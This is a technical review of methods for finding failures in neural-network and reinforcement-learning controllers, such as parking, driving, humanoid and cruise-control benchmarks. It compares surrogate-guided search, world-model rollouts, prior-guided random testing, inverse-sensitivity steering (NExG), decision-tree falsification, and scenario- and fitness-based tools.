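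*The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) describes INDAGO-Nexus, which also rewards configurations that differ from those it has already selected. On Parking, it found fewer failures than INDAGO (10 against 14.5) but more distinct kinds (7 against 5). It also found more kinds on Driving (5.5 against 3), but not on Humanoid.

Biagiola and Tonella checked that the failing configurations were not impossible by continuing to train the controllers on them, and the controllers learned to pass them. They also reran the recorded failures with the finished controller. On Parking, this produced 31 failures, more than either of INDAGO's best searches.

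### Stale and replayed failures

That result raises the question of how much a search adds to the log it starts from. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with earlier evaluations. One is that the log can be out of date, because the finished controller may pass a test that it failed during training. The team therefore reran the configurations with the final controller. On Parking, only 2.0 per cent of the results changed, but failures are so rare that these changes turned well over half of the recorded ones into passes, and the failure rate fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per cent.

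On Humanoid, 7.9 per cent of the results changed, compared with 10.0 per cent on DonkeyCar, the simulator behind the Driving benchmark. More DonkeyCar results changed from pass to failure (291) than from failure to pass (227). The controller may have lost some abilities later in training, but chance may also explain part of this, since the simulator can give different results for the same test.

The other problem is that a search starting from recorded failures may find those failures again. Xu and colleagues counted a failure as novel only if its configuration, rounded to four decimal places, differed from that of every recorded failure. In one genetic search on DonkeyCar, 50 tests produced 36.8 failures on average, of which 33.0 were replays of recorded ones. INDAGO's 42 Driving failures may also include many replays.

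A replayed failure is still a weakness that engineers should fix, but it doesn't show that the search found something new. The rule is also lenient, because it counts a track as new if one bend changes by a thousandth of a degree, so the team also grouped the novel failures by trajectory. The 3.8 novel failures that remained in the DonkeyCar search amounted to about one kind of behaviour.

### DreamTest predicts the run, not just the result

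INDAGO's predictor learns only from an episode's starting configuration and result, while DreamTest, the tool that Xu and colleagues propose, also learns from the steps in between. Its surrogate is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation develops. From a starting configuration, the model predicts the controller's next action, the state that follows, whether the episode ends there, and whether it ends in failure. It then uses these predictions as input for the next step, without running the simulator or the controller.

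DreamTest produces K of these "imagined rollouts" and calculates the score

s = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ P(run k ends at step t) × (failure score of run k at step t).

Suppose a rollout has a 20 per cent chance of ending at step 1, with a failure score of 0.9, and otherwise ends at step 2, with a failure score of 0.1. The total is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The tests with the highest scores go to the simulator.

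The table compares DreamTest with the best other surrogate on each benchmark, using both corrections. The ranking score measures how well a surrogate places failures ahead of passes. A random ranking would score about the same as the failure rate. Each method combined ten copies of its surrogate for the number of novel failures.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
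| Ranking score, DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| Ranking score, best other surrogate | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| Novel failures in 50 tests, DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Novel failures in 50 tests, best other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The differences on Humanoid were not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues also tested a version that predicted failure directly from the configuration, without the rollouts. With the log's original labels, removing the rollouts lowered the ranking score on DonkeyCar from 0.393 to 0.177 but hardly changed it on Humanoid (0.210 to 0.205). Their explanation is that the robot's starting posture largely determines whether it falls, whereas whether a car crashes depends on a long series of interactions with the road.

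The rollouts are not accurate simulations. On DonkeyCar, the predicted car can keep driving after the point where the real one crashed. These errors have a limited effect because DreamTest uses the scores only to choose tests, and the simulator determines whether each test passes or fails.

### Prior Random Testing starts from what people know

A tester may not have a training log, especially if another company trained the controller. Lin and colleagues propose Prior Random Testing, which needs neither a log nor a learned model. Before testing, a person names the value of each input that they think makes the task hardest and sets a number for how confident they are.

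The program spreads its tests evenly by placing each new one as far as possible from earlier tests. Finding the emptiest spot is very hard with many inputs, so the program handles the inputs one at a time. Suppose an input ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0.3 and 0.8. The midpoint between them, 0.55, is 0.25 from the nearest test, but 0 is 0.3 away, so the program picks a value near 0. The method therefore favours the extremes, which is useful if they are the hardest values. If the middle is harder, a simple formula moves tests from the edges to the middle and vice versa.

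Lin and colleagues compared the method with random testing and four other methods: the fuzzers MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, which alter earlier tests; QD, which searches for varied behaviour; and G-Model, which generates tests with a diffusion model. The controllers they tested were much better than STARLA's, with between 56 and 226 failures in 100,000 random tests. The table shows the average number of tests each method needed to find the first failure.

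| Method | Cart-Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58 to 87 per cent fewer tests than random testing to find a first failure. Its advantage over CureFuzz and QD on Humanoid was not statistically significant. On Cart-Pole, where reward gives no guidance, the three methods that use reward did worse than random testing. The comparison counts only the first failure, which disadvantages methods designed to collect many.

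In Mountain Car, the person's judgement was slightly wrong. Lin and colleagues expected the hardest start to be at the bottom of the valley, at about −0.5, with no speed, but the failures were closer to −0.3. The method still needed far fewer tests than random testing because it also covers the rest of the range. MDPFuzz did better using the reward, but its total of 96 tests excludes the 2,000 passing tests used to prepare it.

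For the other three benchmarks, the human insight was that extreme starting values are harder. This is easy to guess for a pole or a lander, but may not be for a controller with more complicated tasks. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the insight from the benefit of spreading the tests evenly.

### What each method asks of people

With all four methods, people have to define failure and decide which tests are valid. For INDAGO's Driving benchmark, for example, a track must not cross itself and must have at least three bends, none sharper than 170 degrees. The remaining work differs:

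| Method | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| STARLA | Choose realistic changes to states and how coarsely to group them | Translate abstract states into physical conditions |
| INDAGO | Provide a log of configurations and results | Look for patterns in the failing trajectories |
| DreamTest | Provide a log of every step and choose a search method | Look for patterns in the failing trajectories |
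| Prior Random Testing | Name the hardest value of each input and a level of confidence | Look for patterns in the failing starts |

INDAGO requires additional guidance when the log contains few failures. In such cases, Biagiola and Tonella trained the predictor on a hand-chosen measure of how close each episode came to failing. On Driving, they used the car's distance from the centre of the road, and the number of failures found rose from 3 to 10. On Parking, they used the length of the episode, but this made no difference, probably because a long episode may only mean that the car started far from its space.

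Testers get less help with understanding failures than with finding them. Biagiola and Tonella plotted individual trajectories and identified two kinds of parking failure, running out of time and hitting a car in the next space. Xu and colleagues leave readable failure reports to future work. Lin and colleagues could plot the failing starting states for Mountain Car because it has only two inputs, and saw that many clustered together. They did not attempt the same analysis for Humanoid, because even two values for each of its 47 inputs would give more than 100 trillion combinations.

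## How can a designer steer the tests towards chosen states?

In the methods described so far, people set up the search and interpret the results, but the program chooses most of the tests. A designer may want to choose some of them. Suppose a controller must keep a temperature within 2 degrees of a set value, and the largest error in a batch of test runs was 1.4 degrees. The designer may then want to see a run with an error of 1.8 degrees and find out what leads to it. *NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) describes a situation like this and points out that the designer has no method for producing that test.

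The designer gives their tool, also called NeuralExplorer, a target state and a time, and it searches for a starting state from which the system reaches the target at that time. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) describes its successor, which usually comes much closer to the target.

### What falsifiers don't provide

Both papers compare their tools with S-TaLiRo, the toolbox that looks for low robustness by trying random changes. Such tools help a designer find a violation but do little else. Their test runs are scattered over the range of starting states, so a designer can't easily see how neighbouring runs differ. They also need the requirement as a formula, which a designer may not have while the controller is still changing. If the designer changes the requirement, for example by allowing less time to settle, the earlier results lose much of their value.

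A program can score saved runs against a new formula without simulating anything, so the last complaint is only partly right. The designer still loses the search's progress, because the saved runs cluster where the old robustness was low. The complaint about scattered runs still applies to many tools. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe derivative-free heuristic searches as widespread in 2026.

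### Sensitivity and inverse sensitivity

Let ξ(x₀, t) be the state that the closed loop reaches at time t from the starting state x₀. If a designer shifts the start by a vector v, the state at time t shifts by the sensitivity

Φ(x₀, v, t) = ξ(x₀ + v, t) − ξ(x₀, t).

Steering requires the opposite calculation. The designer knows how far the state at time t should move and needs the change in the start that would move it. Let ξ⁻¹(x, t) be the starting state from which the system reaches x at time t. The inverse sensitivity is

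Φ⁻¹(xₜ, v, t) = ξ⁻¹(xₜ + v, t) − ξ⁻¹(xₜ, t),

which is the change in the starting state needed to shift the state at time t by v.

In the one-state system x′ = −x, differences between runs shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every second. Moving the start by 0.1 moves the state after one second by 0.037, so the designer has to move the start by 0.27 to move that later state by 0.1. In any linear system x′ = Ax, moving the start by v moves the state at time t by e^(At)v, and moving the state at time t by v requires moving the start by e^(−At)v, wherever the run starts. A neural controller makes the loop nonlinear, so both changes differ from run to run, and there is usually no formula for them.

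The backward method of Yaghoubi and Fainekos also changes the starting state, but it calculates how strongly a small change at the start affects the gap at the end. In this example, it would multiply the gap by 0.37, which gives a direction for a search that then has to find a suitable step size. Inverse sensitivity would multiply the gap by 2.7, which gives the step that closes it.

The example also shows why some controllers are hard to steer. A controller that quickly corrects disturbances shrinks the differences between runs, so shifting a later state even slightly may require a starting state outside the allowed range.

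### Learning from pairs of runs

Calculating ξ⁻¹ directly would mean running the system backwards in time, which many simulators can't do. Both tools avoid this by using pairs of ordinary runs. If two runs start at x₀ and x₀′ and are at xₜ and xₜ′ at time t, then

Φ⁻¹(xₜ, xₜ′ − xₜ, t) = x₀′ − x₀.

In the one-state system, runs that start at 1.00 and 1.01 are about 0.0037 apart after one second. This gives one training example, which is that shifting the state 0.368 by 0.0037 at time 1 requires changing the start by 0.01. Each time step gives another example, so two 250-step runs give about 250. A neural network learns from these examples to estimate the inverse sensitivity for other states, shifts and times. This network is separate from the controller and treats the controller and plant together as a black box.

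NeuralExplorer pairs every run with every other, however far apart they are. NExG starts 40 runs at random states, gives each one 10 neighbours that start within 0.01 of it, and pairs each run only with its own neighbours. Over such small distances, inverse sensitivity is close to linear and should be easier to learn. Training took 8 to 14 minutes per system, up to 60 per cent less than for NeuralExplorer, and the network's average relative error was 4 to 17 per cent.

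NExG trains faster than NeuralExplorer but needs more simulations. With 40 starting runs, NeuralExplorer gets 780 pairs from 40 simulations, while NExG gets 400 pairs from 440. If the simulator is slow, NExG could take longer to prepare overall.

The version of NExG used in the experiments learns only the direction in which to change the starting state, because very small vectors are hard to learn accurately. It sets the length of the change in proportion to the remaining gap to the target state.

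### The ReachDestination algorithm

The designer supplies a target state z, a time t, a tolerance δ and a maximum number of simulations. The algorithm also needs a first run, called the anchor, which usually starts at a random allowed state. It then works as follows:

1. Read off the anchor's starting state x₀ and its state xₜ at time t.
2. Compute the gap w = z − xₜ and its length d. Stop if d is no larger than δ or if no simulations remain.
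3. Set v = s × w. The scaling factor s, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gap to cover in one step.
4. Get the network's estimate of the change in the start that would shift xₜ by v.
5. Add this change to x₀. If the result lies outside the allowed range, use the nearest allowed state.
6. Add v to xₜ, assuming that the step had exactly the intended effect.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there have been p changes. The number p is the correction period.
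8. Simulate the system from the new x₀, make this run the new anchor and go back to step 1.

The algorithm returns the last run, the number of simulations and the remaining distance to the target.

Suppose the system is x′ = −x, the anchor starts at 1.0 and the designer wants the state to be 0.5 after one second. The anchor reaches 0.368, so the gap is 0.132. With s = 0.25 and p = 2, each step should cover 0.033, which requires raising the start by 0.09. After two steps the start is 1.18, and a simulation from there reaches 0.434, leaving half of the gap. The next round halves it again.

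The simulation in step 8 corrects for the network's errors, which add up over several steps. Only a real run can show where the system ends up, but frequent corrections require more simulations. In one illustration in the *NExG* paper, the algorithm needed 23 simulations when it corrected after every step and 7 when it corrected after every fourth step.

Step 5 keeps the tests realistic, but it can make the search take a less direct path. On one system with four state variables, the second variable had to start between −0.5 and 0. The search reached the edge of this range and had to detour along it.

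### How many simulations does it take?

If the network were exact, each simulation would reduce the gap to (1 − sp) times its previous length, because the p steps each cover a share s. The number of simulations needed to get from a distance d to within δ would be

k = log(d/δ) / −log(1 − sp),

rounded up. The table tests this formula on system #7, which has three state variables, with d = 0.39 and δ = 0.004.

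| s | p | sp | Simulations by the formula | Simulations reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 456 | 418 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 90 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 44 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 44 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The formula works well here, and the number of simulations depends almost entirely on the product sp. A designer can therefore take many small steps between simulations instead of a few large ones with almost no extra compute, since each network query takes very little.

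The formula is less accurate on other systems. For s = 0.01 and p = 1, it gives 466 simulations on system #1 and 451 on system #11, while Goyal and colleagues report 528 and 381. This is probably because NExG learns only directions. Its steps fall short in a system that shrinks differences between runs and go too far in one that magnifies them.

### When does it reach the target?

Goyal and colleagues also prove that the algorithm converges with an imperfect network, under four conditions:

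- Two runs that start a certain distance apart are between η₁ and η₂ times as far apart at time t.
- For shifts up to a size r, the network's error is at most ε_rel times the length of the true inverse sensitivity, plus a fixed amount ε_abs.
- The errors are small enough that γ = 1 − ε_rel × η₂/η₁ is positive and R = ε_abs × η₂/γ is at most r.
- Any starting state is allowed, and s lies between R/d and the smaller of r/d and 1/p, where d is the initial distance.

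The distance to the target after k simulations is then at most

(1 − spγ)ᵏ × d + R/s.

The first term shrinks with every simulation, a little more slowly than in the ideal case. The second does not shrink, so the theorem guarantees only that the algorithm gets within about R/s of the target.

The ratio η₂/η₁ is the most that the system stretches a difference divided by the least. If the network's relative error is 5 per cent, the ratio has to stay below 20 for the guarantee to hold. If differences double every second in one direction and halve in another, the ratio is 16 after two seconds and 64 after three, so the guarantee is lost during the third second. Goyal and colleagues warn that the method can fail badly in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow exponentially.

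Goyal and Duggirala had found that NeuralExplorer could still get much closer to its target on two well-known chaotic systems, the Lorenz and Rössler equations. After five rounds, the average remaining distance was between 5 and 17 per cent of the initial distance, depending on the target. The theorem may also explain why NeuralExplorer often stalled near its target. On the four systems that Goyal and colleagues examined, its error did not fall towards zero for very small shifts, so it could be larger than the step near the target.

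The experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions, though. The theorem assumes that the network estimates the full inverse sensitivity, while the tested network gives only a direction. The theorem also allows any starting state, while the tests restrict the starting states. Finally, the theorem limits s. If the network is reliable only for shifts of about 0.01, the distance between neighbours in training, then s has to be below 0.03 for system #7, but the main tests used 0.5. A designer will rarely be able to check the conditions, because η₁ and η₂ are hard to calculate for a real system. The theorem helps explain why the method tends to work, but the evidence that it works has to come from the tests.

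### Results for chosen targets

Goyal and colleagues used 20 systems with neural controllers and two to six state variables, including pendulums, a unicycle and adaptive cruise control. For each system, they ran each tool 250 times with random anchors, times and reachable targets. They allowed 30 simulations per run and set s = 0.5 and p = 2. Since sp is then 1, one simulation would be enough with an exact network.

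NExG needed 4 to 17 simulations on average, depending on the system, and ended with 0.3 to 3.9 per cent of the initial distance remaining. NeuralExplorer used 10 to 30 simulations and ended with 4.3 to 22.5 per cent remaining. On system #12, for example, NeuralExplorer had 13.8 per cent of the distance left after all 30 simulations, while NExG had 0.6 per cent left after four.

A designer also needs to know which states the tool can reach. For system #1, the team estimated the reachable set, or all states the loop can be in at a given time. They used a modified ReachDestination to push the state as far as possible in each direction and drew a box around the results. They then picked 200 random points in the box as targets, and NExG came within 0.004 of 137 of them.

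The other 63 points are not necessarily failures of the tool. For most of them, the best start that NExG found was on the edge of the allowed range, so the system can probably reach them only from outside that range. The corners of a box can easily lie outside the true reachable set, and coverage was much better when the team drew a tighter outline. However, NExG helped draw that outline, so if there were a region it could never reach, the outline might leave that region out and the test would not reveal the gap.

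The doctoral thesis *Behavioral validation in Cyber-physical systems* (Goyal, 2022) describes a check that avoids this problem by simulating the system from starting states spread over the allowed range. It uses the resulting states as targets, so every target is known to be reachable.

### The comparison with S-TaLiRo

NExG can also search for violations of one type of requirement, which forbids the system from entering a given box of states during a given time interval. It picks a random point in the box as its target, then finds the time when the anchor comes closest to that point. It then calls ReachDestination until a run enters the box.

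The table shows seven of the 20 systems, with averages over 250 searches. S-TaLiRo could use up to 100 simulations per search on systems #1 to #16 and up to 150 on the rest, while NExG could use up to 50. The last column gives the number of searches NExG needs to save as many simulations as the 440 used in its training.

| System (state variables) | S-TaLiRo: simulations | S-TaLiRo: robustness | NExG: simulations | NExG: robustness | Searches to break even |
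|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #1 (2) | 12 | −0.01 | 3 | −0.01 | 49 |
| #3 (2) | 8 | −0.02 | 4 | −0.014 | 110 |
| #8 (3) | 36 | 0.008 | 9 | 0.001 | 17 |
| #9 (4) | 76 | 0.005 | 22 | 0.005 | 9 |
| #11 (4) | 95 | 0.031 | 3 | −0.016 | 5 |
| #17 (6) | 150 | 0.10 | 15 | −0.001 | 4 |
| #20 (6) | 145 | 0.14 | 34 | 0.015 | 4 |

NExG used fewer simulations on all 20 systems, and its advantage was largest on those with four or six variables. On system #11, S-TaLiRo used 95 of its 100 simulations on average and usually seems to have failed, while NExG needed three.

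NExG's average robustness stayed positive on systems #8, #9 and #20, so at least some of its searches there ended without a violation. The paper gives no success rates, so we can't tell how many. Simulation counts are also misleading when searches fail, because a failed search adds 50 simulations to NExG's total but 100 or 150 to S-TaLiRo's.

The type of requirement also favours NExG. On system #11, the forbidden box is only 0.05 wide in each of four variables, so the task is to hit a small target, which is what ReachDestination does. Requirements such as "speed stays below 120" forbid a much larger set of states. Some of the forbidden boxes aren't dangerous. On system #17, a cruise-control benchmark, the car in front is more than 80 metres ahead in the "unsafe" states. The comparison is good evidence that NExG can reach chosen states, but weaker evidence that it is good at finding the failures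 engineers care about.

The two tools can also work together. In one case, S-TaLiRo found no violation in 100 simulations. Goyal and colleagues gave the run that had come closest to one to NExG as the anchor, and found a violation at the fourth simulation. They transferred the run by hand and show only this one example, but the idea is sensible because a global search can find a promising region and NExG can then cover the remaining distance to a violation.

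### When does the training pay off?

Across all 20 systems, NExG saved an average of 59 simulations per search, so it makes up for its 440 training simulations after about eight searches. This takes only four searches on the cruise-control systems, but can take 50 or more on the smallest systems. S-TaLiRo is the better choice for a single search.

Goyal and colleagues give two arguments against the objection that training makes the comparison unfair. They say that the network learns a general property of the system, which a designer can use for many tasks, and that they wanted to show the value of learning in advance, not to compete with S-TaLiRo. The first argument is sound if the designer has many questions about the same controller. But sensitivity depends on the whole closed loop, so if the designer finds a failure and retrains the controller, the old network no longer describes the system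 and the designer needs 440 new simulations. The second argument is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, where they describe the technique as outperforming the best falsifiers.

The comparison is similar for computing time. On one benchmark, NeuralExplorer found a violation in 2.5 seconds, while S-TaLiRo took 11 seconds with its faster setting. But training the inverse-sensitivity network took at least ten minutes on each system for which Goyal and Duggirala report it. Saving 8.5 seconds per search, NeuralExplorer would need about 70 searches to make up for ten minutes of training. Goyal and Duggirala also acknowledge that S-TaLiRo was faster in some other examples.

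For small systems, a designer may not need a trained network. With four state variables, the designer can run four extra simulations from slightly shifted starts to see how each variable affects the state at time t. Solving four linear equations then gives the inverse sensitivity near that run. Each round takes five simulations, so a three-round search would need 15, without any training. The *NExG* paper does not test this simpler method, which would be a fairer baseline than random search for reaching a given state.

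It's also unclear how well NExG would work on larger systems. The team tested it on three systems with seven to nine variables and no neural controller. NExG averaged 15 to 29 simulations and S-TaLiRo 112 to 150, but NExG's average robustness was negative on only one of the three systems.

A more serious limit is that NExG can change only the starting state. It can't handle external inputs that vary during a run, such as the car's throttle or the magnet's reference position in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks. Goyal and colleagues leave such inputs to future work.

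### What a designer can do with it

Designers can ask questions that have no pass or fail answer. In Mountain Car, Goyal and Duggirala wanted to know how far up the left hill the car could go and still reach the top of the right one. They gave NeuralExplorer targets further and further to the left. When the car started between −0.55 and −0.45, the furthest point was at a distance of about 1.17. When they widened the range to between −0.60 and −0.40, it was about 1.30, although the network had not been trained on the wider range. Both numbers are the furthest that the search found, so the true limits may be higher.

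The designer doesn't have to know exactly when the system should reach the target. NeuralExplorer can try every time step in an interval, which Goyal and Duggirala used to find starting states that bring a quadrotor to a given place. The designer can also choose the path. NExG normally moves the state at time t straight towards the target, but it can instead change one variable at a time.

A designer can also stop ReachDestination early to produce a near miss, as Goyal and colleagues suggest. A near miss is a run that meets the requirement but comes within a chosen distance of violating it. With sp = 0.5 and an accurate network, a search that starts 0.4 from its target produces runs that end about 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 away. A designer could compare these runs to see what changes as the system gets closer to failing. However, the algorithm controls the distance only at time t, so the designer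 still has to check the whole trajectory, because the run may violate the requirement at another time.

A network that estimates the forward sensitivity Φ can also use one simulated run to predict many neighbouring runs at once. Goyal's thesis uses a simulated run from the centre of the allowed range to predict runs from its corners. The errors grow with distance from the simulated run, so the predictions can help the designer choose tests but can't replace them.

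All of these uses require the designer to name a complete target state. In the cruise-control systems, a designer who wants to see the cars 5 metres apart also has to choose both cars' speeds and accelerations. The system may be unable to reach the chosen state, even if the cars can be 5 metres apart at other speeds.

### Are the results easier to understand?

*NExG* claims in its abstract to improve "quality (explainability)". Nearly the same sentence in Goyal's thesis, from the same year, has "quality (coverage)" instead. The experiments measure coverage, at least for small systems. The evidence for explainability is mainly pictures of two-variable systems, in which S-TaLiRo's starting states are scattered over a box and NExG's form a short path towards a violation.

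If each step along a path towards the violation raises the starting velocity, the designer learns that, near this anchor, higher velocities bring the system closer to failing. The designer can then test this by choosing new targets on either side. Julian and colleagues did something similar by hand when they repeated their attack on the taxiing aircraft from different positions.

But the path records how the search reached the failure, and a search from another anchor may take a different path. The path doesn't show where the failing region ends, or which of the controller's actions led to the failure. The sensitivity network doesn't show this either, since it treats the closed loop as a black box. With six variables, the designer can't view the whole path in one picture.

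Goyal and Duggirala argue that their method is most valuable when a search finds no violation. In that case, S-TaLiRo gives the designer a set of runs and the one that came closest to a violation. Inverse sensitivity also lets the designer ask how the starting state would have to change for that run to enter the unsafe set. If the new starting state lies outside the allowed range, this suggests why the search found no violation, but it doesn't prove that the system is safe.

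They also coloured starting states by how close their runs came to the unsafe set. In one example, runs from the lower left of the allowed range entered the unsafe set or came close to it, while those from the upper right stayed further away. Such a map is easy to read with two variables, and the designer can redraw it for a different unsafe set.

This makes it plausible that steering helps designers understand a system, but none of the experiments involved designers. They measured distances, simulations and robustness, but not whether a person with NExG finds the cause of a failure sooner, or predicts the controller's behaviour better, than a person with S-TaLiRo's scattered runs.

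### Steering by regions

*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents a method that works with regions instead of single target states and can handle external inputs. The tool, FlexiFal, divides each run into equal intervals and keeps the input constant in each one. It simulates random runs, computes their robustness and trains a decision tree to predict robustness from the starting state and the inputs.

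FlexiFal then finds the branch of the tree with a predicted violation, or the branch closest to one, and extracts its conditions. In one example, where a quantity x must stay above zero for 15 seconds, the conditions amount to an input called phi being at most 4.18. The tool simulates random runs that meet these conditions. If it doesn't find enough violations, it adds the new runs to its data and retrains the tree.

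A designer can read such a condition directly and could narrow or replace it before the next round, although FlexiFal runs without this step. The tree depends on the formula, so if the requirement changes, the program has to score the saved runs again and build a new tree. It doesn't need new simulations.

FlexiFal also has a version that uses a neural network to predict the state itself, and a designer could reuse that network for different unsafe sets. It needs much more training than NExG's network. For the car transmission, Kundu and colleagues trained it on ten million data points, which took four hours.

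## What should the designer supply, and what can the program supply?

A designer could step in between FlexiFal's rounds, but most tools are designed for people to contribute before the search starts or after it ends. Whether people should do more depends on what they know that isn't already in the program, and on whether they can express it in a form the search can use.

### Setting up, watching and steering

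People can monitor or steer a search, as well as set it up and read its report. Yu and colleagues review fuzz testing of software in general and classify 25 tools by the stages at which people can monitor or steer the search. A tool can appear in several rows of the table.

| Stage of the search | Tools that let people monitor | Tools that let people steer |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the program for testing | 1 | 12 |
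| Choosing the starting inputs | 5 | 14 |
| Deciding which input to work on next | 1 | 8 |
| Generating new inputs | 3 | 3 |
| Running the tests | 23 | 0 |

Almost all of these tools let people watch the tests run, but people do most of their guiding before the tests start. To act on what they see, they usually have to change the settings and start again. A few tools are exceptions, such as FuzzSplore, which lets an analyst move computing time from one fuzzer to another during a campaign.

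Steering takes experts' time, doesn't scale well to large programs, and its results depend on who does it. Yu and colleagues also find that research on human involvement has declined as language models take over roles once meant for experts.

Controller designers have the same options. With Prior Random Testing, the designer makes a judgement before the search, whereas a designer using NExG can pick a new target after each search. The review doesn't measure which level of involvement finds more faults, so evidence on that has to come from experiments with particular tools.

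### VerifAI: the designer writes a scenario

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit in which the designer says what may vary and the program chooses the variations. The designer supplies a simulator, a model of the system with its controller, a property to check, and a description of the surroundings. The description is a short program in Scenic, a language for placing objects in a scene at random within stated limits.

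One of their Scenic programs recreates a 2017 accident in Tempe, Arizona. A car turning left hit a self-driving car that was going straight through an intersection, where stopped traffic had blocked the view between them. The program puts one car in the through lane and one in the turning lane. It places a third car, which blocks the view, up to half a metre to either side of a chosen spot, and a fourth 5 to 8 metres behind that. VerifAI draws new positions for every run. The team used these variations to study how much warning the self-driving car would need from a "smart intersection" to avoid the crash reliably.

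VerifAI can also search for violations. In another experiment, a car had to change lanes to get around traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The designers let the program vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. The search, guided by robustness, found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The moving car then began to change lanes too late, and the cars crashed.

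The search used a few meaningful features instead of the pixels of each camera image, so an engineer can understand the failure straight away. The designers had to include colour among these features, but they didn't have to suspect that orange cars were a problem. The program could not have found this failure if every broken-down car had been blue.

The designer can also choose which features of the plant to vary. For a Cart-Pole controller, Dreossi and colleagues varied the pole's mass and length as well as the starting position and angle, and the controller failed in 38 of 1,000 sampled settings. These are demonstrations, and the team did not test whether designers tend to choose the right features.

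### ATheNA: the engineer writes part of the score

A designer who suspects where the failures are can also put that suspicion into the fitness function. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, tested this with ATheNA, which combines two scores:

f = p × fₐ + (1 − p) × fₘ.

fₐ is the robustness and fₘ is the engineer's score. The weight p ranges from 0, which uses only the engineer's score, to 1, which uses only robustness. The search looks for tests with a low f.

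For the requirement that a car's speed stay below 120, a simple engineer's score is the average braking minus the average throttle, each as a share of its range. Suppose test A has an average throttle of 80 out of 100 and average braking of 65 out of 325. Its engineer's score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If its robustness, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, is 0.10 and p is 0.5, the combined score is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.25.

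Test B has the same braking but an average throttle of only 40, so the engineer's score is −0.2. With a robustness of 0.06, its combined score is −0.07. The search therefore ranks test A ahead of test B, even though test B came closer to violating the requirement. The combined score can be negative even when the car meets the requirement, as it did in both tests, so ATheNA stops only when the robustness itself is negative.

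The experiment covered 7 models and 27 requirements from the ARCH-COMP competition. The team tested 12 of the requirements with a second range of inputs as well, which gave 39 combinations of requirement and input range. They tried seven weights on each combination, with 50 runs per weight and up to 300 simulations per run. The table shows how many of the 1,950 runs for each weight found a violation.

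| Score that guided the search | Runs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness only | 1,121 | 57.5% |
| Engineer's score only | 1,118 | 57.3% |
| Equal mix (p = 0.5) | 1,275 | 65.4% |
| Best weight for each combination | 1,354 | 69.4% |

Formica and colleagues report that the two mixed versions found failure-revealing tests in a larger share of runs than robustness alone, by 7.9 and 11.9 percentage points, and than the engineer's score alone, by 8.1 and 12.1 points. In relative terms, the equal mix succeeded about 14 per cent more often than robustness alone.

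The equal mix is the fairer of the two versions. The team chose the best weights using the same runs they then counted, so part of the best-weight version's lead is luck. That version also could not do worse than either score alone, because the choices included p = 0 and p = 1. A designer with a new system wouldn't know the best weight in advance, but the weight matters little on average, since all the mixes from p = 0.2 to p = 0.8 found between 1,205 and 1,275 violations.

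The weight can still matter a lot for a single requirement. One transmission requirement is that first gear, once engaged, must stay engaged for 2.5 seconds. The engineer's score alone found a violation in 36 per cent of runs, the equal mix in 12 per cent and robustness alone in 4 per cent. The equal mix did worse than the better single score on 10 of the 39 combinations.

The average gain also depends on which cases are included. To allow a broader comparison, the team added second input ranges for requirements on which the tools had performed alike. The equal mix led robustness by 5.8 points on the 27 original combinations and by 12.7 points on the 12 added ones.

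Almost none of the gain came from neural controllers. On the six combinations that involve the magnet or the steam condenser, robustness alone succeeded in 46 per cent of runs and the equal mix in 47 per cent. A designer can easily guess that more throttle makes a car go faster, but it's harder to guess which reference positions will make a neural network fail to control a magnet.

### Who wrote the engineers' scores?

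ATheNA's developers also wrote the scores for the main experiment. One of them spent about five hours on each model, reading publications, inspecting its structure and trying about ten inputs. The team then met and spent around five minutes writing a score for each requirement. They say they didn't know why the requirements failed.

This arrangement could favour ATheNA, because its developers had a reason to write good scores and the benchmarks were already well known. Some of the scores are also very specific. The one for the first-gear requirement rewards throttle values close to 35, 0 and 50 per cent at the first three control points, which almost amounts to writing the test itself.

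Formica and colleagues argue that the arrangement puts ATheNA at a disadvantage, since engineers usually know their own models much better. That is plausible for known dangers, but a controller's designers may also hold the assumption that caused its fault, and a score based on that assumption would lead the search away from the failure. The team acknowledges that such scores are biased and can concentrate a search where there are no failures. They suggest searching with robustness alone first, then with the engineer's score, and only then with a mix of the two.

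They also asked two mechatronics undergraduates to write scores. After a 20-minute briefing, each student received short descriptions of six models and requirements. The students had up to 15 minutes to write each score and took 6.1 minutes on average. The team tested each score in one run of up to 1,500 simulations, and 8 of the 12 runs found a violation.

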